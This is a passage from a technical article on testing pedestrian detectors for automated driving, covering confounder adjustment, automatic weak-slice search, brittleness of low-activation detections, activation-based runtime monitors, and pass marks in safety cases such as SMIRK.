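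Stratifying requires a lot of data because each additional confounder multiplies the number of cells. Even with 2,000 people and only two distances, comparing 200 high-contrast and 600 low-contrast distant people gives a 95% margin of error of about ±7 points, so the test could miss a modest effect of contrast at that distance. If a cell contains no high-contrast people, the tester can't make the comparison and should report a gap.

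The bins also have to be narrow enough. If "near" covers everything up to 25 metres, low-contrast people may still be further away on average than other people in that bin.

Before adjusting for a condition, a tester should check whether it is a separate cause or part of how the condition under test harms detection. If it is part of that harm, the difference should stay in the comparison. Distance, for example, harms detection largely by making people smaller in the image, so comparing near and far people with the same height in pixels removes most of the effect that the test is meant to measure.

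### Matching similar people

Matching avoids fixed bins by pairing each person in one group with the most similar person in the other. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, used it to test whether certain digital figures in the CARLA simulator are inherently hard to recognise. Their counterfactual question was how the network would have performed with a different figure in the same situation. They answered it using the closest existing example rather than generating a new image.

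Their data covered 24,424 appearances of pedestrians. For each one, the team recorded the distance, the visible share of the body, the number of pixels, the size of the box and its horizontal position, scaled every property from 0 to 1, and looked for the nearest neighbour in these five dimensions. They discarded pairs more than 0.2 apart. With *M* as the set of remaining pairs and *P* as the performance on one person, the matched gap is:

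$$\Delta_{\text{matched}}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(x,y)\in M}\big(P(x)-P(y)\big)$$

Performance here is the IoU between the pixels a segmentation network assigns to a person and the person's true pixels. Two figures, numbers 9 and 23, had the lowest average IoU. The table shows how far they were behind four of the best figures.

| Better figure | Figure 9: ordinary gap | Figure 9: matched gap | Figure 23: ordinary gap | Figure 23: matched gap |
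|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 24 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 26 | 0.18 | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Figures 9 and 23 look equally weak in an ordinary comparison. After matching, most of the gap for figure 9 disappears, because it had mainly appeared in harder situations. The gap for figure 23 grows slightly, so the figure itself is a likely cause. More training images of figure 23 could help, but more of figure 9 probably wouldn't.

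An engineer can also use the pairs to decide what to investigate next. Figure 4 had an average IoU of 0.41 when it appeared in situations like those of figure 9, compared with 0.60 in its other appearances. The engineer can then examine what the difficult situations have in common without knowing the answer in advance.

Matching balances only recorded properties. Contrast and lighting were not among the five, so they could still explain part of figure 23's weakness. The limit of 0.2 is also fairly loose, since two people can differ by a fifth of the full range in distance and still form a pair. The analysis left out everyone with an IoU of zero, so it measures how well the network outlined people it had at least partly found. A test for missed pedestrians would have to include those with an IoU of zero and compare hits with misses.

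### Regression

Regression estimates the effects of several conditions at once from all the pedestrians. For an outcome with two values, such as found or missed, the usual form is logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds of being found. With *r* as recall and two yes-or-no conditions:

$$\ln\frac{r}{1-r}=\beta_0+\beta_1\cdot\text{low contrast}+\beta_2\cdot\text{far}$$

In the example where contrast has no real effect, a model with only contrast gives β<sub>1</sub> = −0.81, because the odds fall from 9 to 1 at high contrast to 4 to 1 at low contrast. When distance is added to the model, β<sub>1</sub> becomes zero and β<sub>2</sub> is −2.10.

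Regression can handle more conditions than stratifying can, but it relies on assumptions about the shape of each effect. Smajić found that recall on the rendered images fell noticeably only above 40% occlusion, and a straight line would not fit that pattern. The tester can use bins or a flexible curve instead. If low contrast does more harm at long range, the model also needs a term for the combination of contrast and range.

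The regression also produces estimates for combinations that hardly occur in the data, where the result depends entirely on the formula. When two conditions nearly always change together, such as distance and box height, the way the regression divides the effect between them can vary widely between samples. Stratifying by the most important confounder first is therefore a useful check on the regression.

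### Changing one condition in a simulator

Researchers can use a simulator to separate conditions before the test begins. In 2021, Gannamaneni and colleagues trained a segmentation network on 7,394 CARLA images, using five random starting points. They then built test sets around one isolated pedestrian. In one set, the same figure appeared in 2,046 images at different positions, from 10 to 35 metres away, and facing different ways. In another, they kept the position fixed and changed the figure, using all 26 figures in 181 images, and then repeated the set at night.

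The study tested whether weak spots mirror the training data. If they did, an engineer could find weaknesses by counting training examples and fix them by adding more. The study found no direct link, in either direction, between weak spots and imbalances in how often pedestrians appeared. In the matching study, for example, figure 8 had far fewer training examples than figure 9 but a much higher average IoU. Counting training images therefore cannot replace measuring recall in each slice.

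Performance also varied strongly for the same figure in ordinary scenes, possibly because of distance. Testing figures at a fixed position has the advantage of ruling out distance as the cause of any difference in performance between them.

Changing one setting often changes several things in the image. Moving a person further away makes them smaller and puts them in front of a different part of the wall. Changing a figure may change its height and clothing as well as its face. The tester should therefore measure contrast, size and occlusion again in the rendered image to check which stayed the same.

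A result from one scene may also not hold in another. A dark coat might make no difference at noon on an empty road but a large difference at dusk beside a hedge. Testers can address this by repeating the same change in many scenes and reporting how much its effect varies. Even then, the result applies to rendered people and may not hold for real ones. In Smajić's thesis, detectors did worse on the closest pedestrians in the rendered images, while the closest pedestrians in CityPersons were the easiest to find.

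### Searching for weak slices automatically

All these methods start with a condition that someone already suspects. An automatic search instead tries every slice the labels allow and returns the worst. Nine conditions with two values each give 18 slices with one condition and 144 slices that combine two, or 162 in total.

Real images rarely have such labels. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) generate them with CLIP, a model that converts pictures and text into lists of numbers, which are close together when the picture and text match. They cut each pedestrian out of the image, compare the cutout with descriptions of age, gender, skin colour, clothing colour and blur, and use the closest description as the label.

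An algorithm called SliceLine then ranks the slices. For a slice *S* of the dataset *D*, with error rates *e<sub>S</sub>* and *e<sub>D</sub>*, the score is:

$$\text{score}(S)=\alpha\,\frac{e_S-e_D}{e_D}-(1-\alpha)\,\frac{|D|-|S|}{|S|}$$

The first part raises the score of slices with a high error rate, and the second lowers the score of small slices. With the usual α of 0.95 and an overall error rate of 10%, a slice with 20% of the people and a 15% error rate scores 0.28. A slice with 1% of the people scores −1.15 even if the detector misses half of them. The search therefore tends to miss small groups such as wheelchair users, and the tester has to check those separately.

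Wrong labels dilute real differences, because each slice contains people who belong in the other. Gannamaneni and colleagues check 60 cutouts per label by hand to estimate its precision, the share of labels that are correct. Let *q*<sub>1</sub> be the precision of "dark coat" and *q*<sub>0</sub> the precision of "no dark coat", with observed error rates *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>0</sub>. The corrected error rate for people who really wear dark coats is:

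$$e_{\text{corr}}=\frac{q_0\,e_1-(1-q_1)\,e_0}{q_1+q_0-1}$$

If the labels have a precision of 80% for pedestrians in the slice and 70% for everyone else, and the observed error rates are 20% and 12%, the corrected rates are 23.2% and 7.2%. The corrected gap is therefore 16 points, compared with an observed gap of 8. The correction divides by the sum of the two precisions minus one. When that number is close to zero, the labels are hardly better than guesses, and the method discards the slice.

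The team tested the correction on 202,599 celebrity portraits whose true attributes were known. The network had to recognise a person and often failed when the person wore a hat. For women in hats, the true error rate was 69%. CLIP's labels alone gave an estimate of 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%. The corrected search found the six worst slices among its first seven results. But the correction can overestimate the error rate. For people with a hat and no beard, it gave 69% when the true rate was 51%.

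The formula assumes that the labelling errors are independent of the detector's errors. The team found that this isn't always true, but measuring the connection would have taken too much manual work. In poor light, CLIP may mislabel the same people the detector misses.

### What the search found in pedestrian models

The 2025 study applied the search to three models. Faster R-CNN is the only object detector among them, and the other two assign pixels to people. For each model, the table shows the slice with the highest error rate among the five top-ranked slices. The average errors are derived from the published gaps.

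| Model and images | Average error | Worst slice | Corrected error | Precision of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 5.7% | occluded, not blurry | 22.1% | "not blurry" 48% |
| SETR, Cityscapes | 1.5% | adult, dark skin | 10.5% | "adult" 99%, "dark skin" 55% |
| Panoptic FCN, RailSem19 (railway scenes) | 64.4% | young, dark skin | 100% | "young" 42%, "dark skin" 56% |

The occlusion result for BDD100K is more trustworthy because the occlusion labels come from the dataset itself, and it also fits what other tests have found. The blur result is doubtful. All five top slices for this detector contain "not blurry", which would mean the detector does worse on sharp images of people. But only 48% of the "not blurry" labels and 71% of the "blurry" labels were correct, so the correction divides the observed gap by 0.19 (0.48 + 0.71 − 1), making it about five times larger.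 With only 60 checks per label, the real factor could be anywhere from about 3 to 50.

The 100% error rate in the railway scenes is also suspicious. The published gap is 46 points above the average, which would put the error at about 110%, so the method seems to have produced an impossible value and then capped it at 100%.

All five top slices for SETR include the label "dark skin". If the weakness is real, it is a serious fairness and safety problem. But according to the manual check, nearly half the people with this label didn't have dark skin, and CLIP may have applied it because of shade or grey light. Comparing people with different skin colours but similar brightness, distance and occlusion, using human-checked labels, would help separate the two explanations. Gannamaneni and colleagues also suggest following a slice search with an analysis of causes.

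They also left out small pedestrians, because CLIP labels them poorly and size would have dominated the ranking. The results therefore don't cover many of the people who are hardest to detect.

Other search methods don't need a list of conditions. DOMINO and Spotlight group images by a network's internal representation and look for groups with many errors, so they can find weaknesses nobody thought of. However, it is hard to tell what the images in a group have in common. On the celebrity portraits, DOMINO's top group contained 64% of all the errors, which made it too broad to suggest a remedy. Spotlight doesn't provide descriptions of its groups.

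Any search through many slices will turn up some that look bad by chance. Suppose a detector's true miss rate is 10% in every slice, and the tester flags slices with at least 1.5 times the average miss rate, the threshold used for Faster R-CNN and SETR. If each of the 162 slices contains 100 people, about 12 will be flagged by chance. The tester should therefore search one half of the data and measure the flagged slices again in the other, keeping all images of the same person or street in the same half. The tester can then use matching or a simulator test to find the cause in slices that are still weak.

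## Finding low-activation cases and measuring how brittle they are

Recall counts a pedestrian as found whether the detector responded strongly or only just enough. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to check how strong the response was, either in the detection scores or inside the network. In *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019) examined how a network's internal responses change when people's legs disappear.

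### Covering people's legs

They trained SqueezeNet, a small network, on CityPersons and searched for feature maps that respond to the lower part of the body. They then covered the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 images from Munich. A feature map counted as activated if its mean value in the lower part of the person's box was higher than its mean over the whole image:

$$\frac{1}{|B_{\text{low}}|}\sum_{p\in B_{\text{low}}}A(p)\;>\;\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{p\in I}A(p)$$

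Here, *A*(*p*) is the activation at position *p*, *B*<sub>low</sub> is the set of positions in the lower part of the box, and *I* is the set of all positions in the map.

The results cover the feature maps of ten channels in the middle and late layers (modules fire5 to fire9). These maps were activated in 80–85% of cases when the legs were visible and in 5–25% when the legs were covered.

Burton and colleagues treat this as evidence against assuming that a test set with some occluded people will reveal a detector's problems with occlusion. A network could pass such a test while relying too heavily on legs, and a count of hits and misses wouldn't show why it missed someone.

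The experiment supports a narrower conclusion about the network itself. The team chose these maps because they respond to lower bodies, so some drop was to be expected. They did not publish a comparison with covered upper bodies or a count of the detections lost. They covered only people the network had detected, so the figures leave out the people it missed, who may well have the weakest activations.

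Three of the ten entries also seem to repeat others. For example, the table lists both channel 264 at the end of fire6 and channel 72 in one of its branches, which are the same filter in SqueezeNet's usual layout. The two entries match for visible legs (84.63%) but not for covered ones (25% and 5%), so the individual figures are less exact than they look.

### What counts as low activation

Researchers define low activation in different ways. The rule above compares the mean activation in a person's box with the image mean, so it ignores absolute strength. A box mean of 2.0 counts as activated if the image mean is 1.0, and so does a box mean of 0.02 if the image mean is 0.01. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, call a neuron activated if its output is above zero, which also treats 0.02 and 2.0 alike.

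A brittleness test needs to rank pedestrians by how strongly the detector responds to them. It is therefore useful to define a low-activation case as a real pedestrian who produces a weak response, measured either in a named internal layer or by the detection score. These measurements can differ. For example, a two-stage detector's backbone may respond strongly to a woman, but if the detector never selects her region as a candidate, she gets no score. The test report therefore has to name the measurement used.

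### Finding the weakest tenth

The tester first lowers the score threshold almost to zero, for example to 0.001. Detection software often has other limits, such as discarding boxes that score below 0.05 or keeping only the best 100 per image, and these need changing too. The tester also saves the boxes before non-maximum suppression, so that a pedestrian in a crowd whose box was deleted as a duplicate isn't mistaken for one the detector responded to weakly.

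For each pedestrian *i* with true box *g<sub>i</sub>*, the tester records the highest score of any matching box, or zero if there is none:

$$s_i=\max_{b\,:\,\mathrm{IoU}(b,g_i)\ge 0.5}\text{score}(b)$$

In a crowd, each box should count only for the person it overlaps most. The tester also records the peak activation inside the true box at a named layer:

$$a_i=\max_{k\in K,\;p\in g_i}\frac{A_k(p)}{q_k}$$

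*K* is a set of channels that respond to people. The tester can check that they do by covering people in the images, as Burton and colleagues did. Dividing by *q<sub>k</sub>*, a typical high value for channel *k*, prevents the channel with the largest values from dominating every result. A larger box contains more positions, so it is more likely to contain a high peak. Comparing people of similar height reduces this effect.

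The last layer isn't always the most informative. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) trained a small network to predict, from four backbone layers, whether a Faster R-CNN detector had missed anything in an image. The second layer had the largest weight on KITTI and the third had the largest on BDD100K, while the first had little weight on either dataset. Recording the peak at two or three layers takes little extra work.

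The tester then ranks the pedestrians by score or activation and takes the lowest tenth. Ranking by score fails if the detector has no matching box for more than a tenth of them, because those pedestrians all score zero and the lowest tenth would be an arbitrary selection from them. Their activations may still differ. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran their eight detectors without a threshold, MGAN had no matching box for 15.1% of pedestrians and CSP had none for 12.6%.

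To see which conditions are over-represented, the tester divides each condition's share of the lowest tenth by its share of the whole test set:

$$O(c)=\frac{\text{share of people with condition } c \text{ in the lowest tenth}}{\text{share of people with condition } c \text{ in the test set}}$$

If 40% of pedestrians in the lowest tenth are heavily occluded, compared with 12% of all pedestrians, the ratio of the two rates is 3.3. In a test set of 2,000 pedestrians, 80 of the 240 who are heavily occluded would be in the lowest tenth, or one in three, compared with about 7% of the other pedestrians. With 200 people in the lowest tenth, the 40% has a margin of error of about ±7 percentage points, so the ratio could be anywhere from 2.8 to 3.9.

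The ratio also has a ceiling, which is 2 for a condition that applies to half of all pedestrians, however weak the responses are. For a rare condition, the ratio can be high by chance. If three of the test set's four wheelchair users are in the lowest tenth, the ratio is 7.5, but it is based on three people, and looking at their images is more useful than calculating an interval. As with slices, a high ratio can also come from confounding.

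### Applying small changes

The tester now takes the images of the people with the lowest activations and changes them in small steps. A reasonable series reduces contrast by 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, tilts the image by 1°, 2° and 3°, and uses a pasted obstacle to hide another 2%, 4% and 6% of the body. A human should find the person just as easily in every version, or the test no longer measures brittleness.

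A group of pedestrians with strong activations goes through the same changes. This group should resemble the weak group in height and, where possible, in occlusion. Otherwise, hiding another 6% of the body could cover all that is still visible of one person but only a small part of what is visible of another.

Some of the people selected for low scores will have scored low partly because of chance details, such as image noise, and their scores will tend to rise in any second image. This rise could make a harmful change look harmless. The tester can avoid this by selecting people in one video frame and taking their starting scores from another.

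### Measuring brittleness

Let *s<sub>i</sub>*(δ) be a person's score after a change of size δ, and τ the score threshold. The share of detections lost is:

$$L(\delta)=\frac{\left|\{i: s_i(0)\ge\tau \text{ and } s_i(\delta)<\tau\}\right|}{\left|\{i: s_i(0)\ge\tau\}\right|}$$

This leaves out people the detector missed before the change. The change may raise some of their scores above the threshold, so the tester should also report new detections.

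The smallest change that loses a person is:

$$\delta_i^{*}=\min\{\delta: s_i(\delta)<\tau\}$$

If the detector still finds a person at the largest change tested, the tester records "more than 20%", for example, and summarises the group by its median. A score can fall at a tilt of 1° and recover at 2°, so the tester has to try every step.

The spread of scores needs no threshold and also works for people the detector misses:

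$$R_i=\max_{\delta}s_i(\delta)-\min_{\delta}s_i(\delta)$$

Scores can't go above 1 or below 0, so differences near the ends look smaller than they are. Converting scores to log odds, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), removes this compression. A fall from 0.99 to 0.92 and one from 0.31 to 0.24 are both 0.07, but in log odds the first is about six times as large.

Flicker measures how often a person appears and disappears in a video. With *h<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) equal to 1 if the detector finds the person in frame *t* and 0 if it doesn't, flicker over *T* frames is:

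$$F_i=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\left|h_i(t)-h_i(t-1)\right|$$

Suppose a detector finds one man in the first five of ten frames and another in every second frame. Recall is 50% for both, but flicker is 0.11 for the first man and 1 for the second. The tester has to leave out frames in which the person is actually hidden, for instance behind a lorry. Flicker is also zero for someone the detector never finds, so it should be reported with recall.

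### One pedestrian worked through

In the first worked example, the boy by the wall had a detection score of 0.31 and the woman in full view had 0.92. Suppose they get the following scores after small changes.

| Change | Boy | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Contrast reduced by 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% | 0.29, 0.26, 0.22, 0.17 | 0.92, 0.91, 0.91, 0.90 |
| Image tilted by 1°, 2°, 3° | 0.30, 0.32, 0.28 | 0.92, 0.91, 0.92 |
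| Another 2%, 4%, 6% of the body hidden | 0.27, 0.23, 0.19 | 0.90, 0.87, 0.84 |

At a threshold of 0.25, the detector misses the boy in four of the ten changed versions and never misses the woman. The smallest changes that make it miss him are a 15% reduction in contrast, which reduces the difference between him and the wall from 10 grey levels to 8.5, and an obstacle that hides another 4% of his body. It still detects him at tilts of up to 3°.

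Measured in log odds, the detector's response varies almost as much for the woman as for the boy, with spreads of 0.78 and 0.83. The untransformed spreads, 0.08 and 0.15, make him look about twice as unstable. The detector keeps finding her because her score starts much further above the threshold.

In a short video, his scores over ten frames might be 0.31, 0.28, 0.23, 0.26, 0.24, 0.30, 0.33, 0.27, 0.22 and 0.29. The detector finds him in seven frames and switches between finding and missing him six times in nine steps, so his flicker is 0.67.

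These results all depend on the detection threshold. At 0.5, the detector misses the boy in every version and every frame, so there is no detection to lose and his flicker is zero, even though changing the threshold doesn't change the network's response to him.

### How many detections are weak

Khoshkdahan and colleagues' four score thresholds roughly show how many pedestrians a detector finds only weakly. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 increases the miss rate from 5.92% to 31.26% for the general-purpose YOLOv12-S and from 1.20% to 8.14% for Cascade R-CNN. YOLOv12-S therefore detects about a quarter of all pedestrians only with scores below 0.5, compared with 7% for Cascade R-CNN.

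Matching starts with the highest scores, so removing weak boxes doesn't affect the matches above them. Subtracting neighbouring miss rates therefore gives the share of pedestrians in each range of scores. The table shows these shares for five of the eight runs, as percentages of all pedestrians.

| Detector | No match | Below 0.25 | 0.25–0.5 | 0.5–0.75 | 0.75 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 89.2 |
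| F2DNet | 3.6 | 7.9 | 8.6 | 19.4 | 60.5 |
| YOLOv12-S | 5.9 | 13.9 | 11.5 | 30.7 | 38.0 |
| YOLOv12-S, trained further on CityPersons | 3.4 | 19.5 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 43.2 |
| MGAN | 15.1 | 26.8 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 53.0 |

A small change could make a detector miss the people who score just above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, every score falls by 0.05, and scores are spread evenly within each range, YOLOv12-S would lose another 6.1% of all pedestrians, and Cascade R-CNN and MGAN would lose about 0.5% each. MGAN misses 44% of people at this threshold, far more than YOLOv12-S, but it has few borderline detections, so a detector with a high miss rate does not necessarily have many fragile detections.

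F2DNet keeps a high recall only at the lower thresholds. At 0.75 it misses 39.5% of pedestrians, although Khoshkdahan and colleagues conclude that both F2DNet and Cascade R-CNN keep a high recall as the threshold rises. MGAN misses more pedestrians at 0.75 (47.0%), but its miss rate rises by only 5 percentage points between 0.25 and 0.75, compared with 28 for F2DNet.

### Why scores from different detectors aren't comparable

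A detector's scores depend on how its designers trained it and how the last layer turns activations into numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose an engineer squares every score. The boxes and their ranking by score stay the same, so the detector is as good as before. But a person detected with a score of 0.6 now gets 0.36 and counts as missed at a threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 restores the original result.

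Many detectors calculate scores with a softmax function, which divides a total of 1 among a fixed list of classes. Abrecht and colleagues warn against reading these scores as probabilities, partly because the real world contains things outside any such list. They add that calibration, the agreement between scores and actual success rates, gets worse on images unlike the training data.

Even two versions of the same detector can be hard to compare, because which one misses fewer people can depend on the confidence threshold. Further training on CityPersons reduced YOLOv12-S's misses from 5.9% to 3.4% with no threshold, but increased them from 19.8% to 22.9% at a threshold of 0.25. The retrained version had a matching box for more people, but more of those boxes scored below 0.25.

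A spread of 0.15 may be large for one detector and ordinary for another. The tester can directly compare pedestrians with low and high activations within one detector, but when comparing different detectors, it is safer to use the share of detections lost at the same number of false positives per image.

### Whether a weak response means a brittle one

It seems natural to expect weak detections to be the brittle ones, and part of this is simple arithmetic. If a score falls steadily as a change grows, the smallest change that loses the person is roughly:

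$$\delta_i^{*}\approx\frac{s_i(0)-\tau}{\text{fall in score per unit of change}}$$

How long a person stays detected depends as much on how fast the score falls as on how far it starts above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.25, a person with a score of 0.31 that falls by 0.01 per step stays detected for about six steps, while someone with a score of 0.92 that falls by 0.20 per step stays detected for only three. The second case could arise if a detector relies almost entirely on a man's legs and a suitcase begins to cover them.

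The best measurements of this relationship come from image classifiers. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, compared two margins for each image *x*. The input margin is the smallest change to the pixels that alters the network's decision *ŷ*, and the logit margin is the gap between the network's two highest raw outputs, *z*<sub>(1)</sub> and *z*<sub>(2)</sub>:

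$$d_{\text{in}}(x)=\inf\{\|\delta\|_\infty:\hat y(x+\delta)\ne\hat y(x)\},\qquad d_{\text{out}}(x)=z_{(1)}-z_{(2)}$$

Here ‖δ‖<sub>∞</sub> is the largest change to any single pixel value. Computing the input margin exactly is infeasible for deep networks, so the team estimated it with an attack that searches for the nearest image that changes the network's result. Computing the logit margin takes only one run of the network.

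They tested 32 classifiers on small pictures of animals, vehicles and other objects, and used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how well the two margins agreed. The correlation is 1 if both margins put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The results ranged from 0.28 to 0.85, and 30 of the 32 were at least 0.68. For two images chosen at random, the one with the smaller logit margin is also the more fragile about 64% of the time at a correlation of 0.28, and about 92% of the time at 0.85.

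A weak-response test can fail badly, as the two exceptions show. For the worst classifier, a logit-margin threshold that caught 95% of the images whose classification a change of eight grey levels could flip would also flag 83% of the images that withstood that change. The other exception had the highest ordinary accuracy of the 32 classifiers, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee that weak outputs identify fragile decisions.

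For these two classifiers, the team trained a small network to estimate fragility from the internal features. This raised the correlations from 0.28 to 0.57 and from 0.43 to 0.62. The features therefore held information about fragility that the final outputs didn't show, which supports recording activations as well as scores.

These results don't carry over directly to pedestrian detectors. All 32 classifiers were specially trained to resist attacks, and Ngnawé and colleagues warn that input margins may mean little for ordinary networks, where nearly every image is close to a different decision. The input margin also measures the worst possible change to the pixels, which is different from a loss of contrast or a slight tilt. A detector can also miss a person because its predicted box shifts.

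Nobody seems to have published the equivalent comparison for pedestrian detectors, but the measurements described above are enough to make it. The tester calculates the rank correlation between each person's original detection score and the smallest change that makes the detector miss them, then repeats the calculation with peak activation in place of the score. A high correlation would justify using weak responses to choose which people to test first. The test should still include a random sample of strong detections, because the score alone would not reveal a confident detection that disappears after a small change.

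### Monitors that read activations while driving

A vehicle on the road has no ground-truth boxes, so it can't identify which real pedestrians produced weak responses. Activation monitors check for signs of trouble without needing these boxes. An early monitor by Cheng and colleagues stores which neurons in a late layer were on or off for each correctly classified training image. In operation, it warns if the new pattern differs from every stored pattern for the predicted class by more than a set number of neurons.

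On handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong 1.19% of the time, a monitor that allowed no differences flagged 7.66% of images. The classifier was wrong on 10.7% of the flagged images, which accounted for about 69% of all its errors. Allowing two differences reduced the flagged share to 0.6% of images. The classifier was wrong on 31.7% of these, but they accounted for only about 16% of its errors. The monitor doesn't measure the strength of an activation, so it detects unfamiliar patterns but can miss a familiar pattern that is weak.

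Keser and Knoll's network predicts more directly whether a detector has missed something. They compared it with monitors that use only the detection scores or only the last layer. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a monitor ranks a random image with a miss above a random image without one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector and images | Scores | Last layer | Four layers |
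|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 0.854 | 0.891 | 0.912 |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.735 | 0.793 | 0.842 |
| DETR, BDD100K | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.716 |

Combining four layers works best in every row, but on the more varied BDD100K images it is only slightly better than using the scores. At the chosen warning level, the four-layer monitor still failed to flag 20% of the KITTI images in which Faster R-CNN had missed something.

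The monitor also produces one output for the whole image and counts missed vehicles as well as missed pedestrians. It averages each feature map over all positions, and a pedestrian 80 pixels tall and 40 wide fills only 0.15% of a 1920 by 1080 pixel image, so a weak response to that person would hardly change the average. *TRIM* (2026) applies the same general idea to sequences of activations instead of single frames, but for detectors that use laser scans rather than camera images.

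Other monitors check image quality. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) added a small branch to a detector and trained it to group images by their type and degree of damage, regardless of content. The branch then measures how far a new image is from typical clean ones. On COCO images with artificial damage, its AUROC for telling damaged from clean images was 0.89 at the mildest level and 0.97 at the most severe. At the same two levels, monitors that used detection scores directly reached at most 0.53 and 0.78, and one based on histograms of activations reached 0.64 and 0.86.

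Part of this advantage probably comes from training on damaged images, although the test used different kinds of damage. The score-based results also come from other detectors. On real snow, fog and rain, the new monitor's AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.97, depending on the dataset, the weather and whether its training included simulated weather.

Becker and colleagues state that the distance from clean images doesn't predict whether an individual detection is correct, because a detector may find people in a damaged image and miss them in a clean one. The boy by the wall is in a sharp, well-lit picture, so a monitor that uses this distance would have no basis for warning about him.

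## Setting pass marks and using the results as safety evidence

A tester who has measured how often a detector misses half-hidden people needs a written requirement to decide whether that rate is low enough. The requirement has to come from what the vehicle must do. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) derives requirements for a self-driving car approaching a crossing in Britain during the day.

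### From stopping the car to a number

The safety requirements start with the whole vehicle, called Ego: "Ego shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing." The detector's requirements follow from this one. When Ego is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify everyone on the crossing or within one metre of it. It may miss a person in no more than one frame in five, because the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. It must also locate pedestrians to within 50 cm of their actual position. The robustness requirements are that it perform as required throughout the operational design domain (ODD) and despite specified faults, such as a scratched lens.

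Written reasons let an assessor check the numbers. Gauerhof and colleagues' figure of 50 metres doesn't follow from the reason they give. They assume a top speed of 60 km/h and braking that removes 20 km/h per second, which would stop the car in three seconds and 25 metres. A distance of 50 metres would fit braking half as hard, or the same braking after a delay of 1.5 seconds. Either assumption could be reasonable, but the team should have stated which one they made, because a person at 50 metres looks half as tall as one at 25.

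The team also wrote 14 requirements for the data and checked JAAD, the dataset of people crossing roads, against them. JAAD has no British crossings, no people with disabilities, no one running and no fog, and most of its pedestrians are much closer than 50 metres. The team concluded that a public dataset like this was not enough.

Their detector's log-average miss rates on JAAD, in percent, show how size and occlusion combine:

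| Height in pixels | Not hidden | 25–75% hidden | Over 75% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–75 | 46.8 | 54.1 | 62.2 |
| 75–100 | 20.2 | 28.9 | 36.5 |
| 100–200 | 8.0 | 16.1 | 25.7 |
| 200–400 | 7.5 | 13.2 | 19.1 |
| 400–600 | 10.8 | 21.2 | 31.0 |

The requirements set no limit for the log-average miss rate, so none of these figures is a pass or a fail. The one-in-five rule has a limit, but the team had no software pipeline for testing it.

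A usable pass mark specifies which pedestrians it covers, what is measured and the limit. For example, it could require that, by day and within 50 metres, the detector miss fewer than 7% of upright pedestrians who are 30–50% hidden, at a score threshold that gives at most one false positive per 1,000 images. It should also state how certain the result must be. If the detector misses 10 of 200 independent people, the measured rate is 5%, but the 95% upper confidence bound is about 8.3%, so the result doesn't establish that the true rate is below 7%. Seven misses out of 200 would establish it at that confidence level. If the result is neither a clear pass nor a clear failure, the tester needs to test more pedestrians.

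### SMIRK from requirements to results

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. SMIRK, the experimental emergency-braking system whose test scenarios appeared earlier, has a complete, public safety case. SMIRK works only in a simulator and within a very simple ODD: a rural road on a clear day, speeds up to 70 km/h, at most one pedestrian, and no other traffic.

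SMIRK's radar looks for an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A YOLOv5 detector then checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian there. Before the car brakes, a second network, the anomaly detector, rejects objects that look unlike the training images.

The developers considered two hazards, failing to brake for a pedestrian and braking for something else. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe, but noted that the driver can still brake. A driver can do almost nothing about sudden unnecessary braking, so they set a very strict limit on false positives and chose a score threshold of 0.448 to meet it on the development images.

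The table compares the main requirements with the results on the final test images, except for processing time, which was measured in the driving tests. The first two results are for children, the group on which the detector performed worst.

| Requirement | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 99.4% |
| Miss rate within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.81% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% for YOLOv5 alone, 0.015% with the anomaly detector |
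| Five-frame sequences with more than one miss | at most 1% | 2.3% |
| Position error within 80 m | at most 50 cm | 12.8 cm at worst |
| Processing time per image | at most 100 ms | 51.6 ms at worst |

YOLOv5 alone exceeds the limit on false positives, so SMIRK needs the anomaly detector to meet it. But once the anomaly detector rejects an object, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the scenario, so one wrong rejection could make it miss a real pedestrian.

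The developers count the five-frame requirement as met, but 2.3% exceeds the 1% their written requirement allows. Elsewhere they apply a limit of 3% without explaining the change. One of the figures may be a misprint, but an assessor would have to settle that before accepting the claim. The two limits on misses are also inconsistent. If misses were independent, a detector with a 7% miss rate would miss the person more than once in about 4% of five-frame sequences. Meeting the 1% limit would require a miss rate of no more than about 3.3%.

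The team tested nine slices: all pedestrians, near and far, walking and running, men and women, children, and "occluded" people. Average precision was lower for the occluded slice and slightly lower for children. The simulated road has no objects that could hide a person, so "occluded" means the person's box touches the edge of the image, and the result doesn't show how well the detector finds people behind parked cars.

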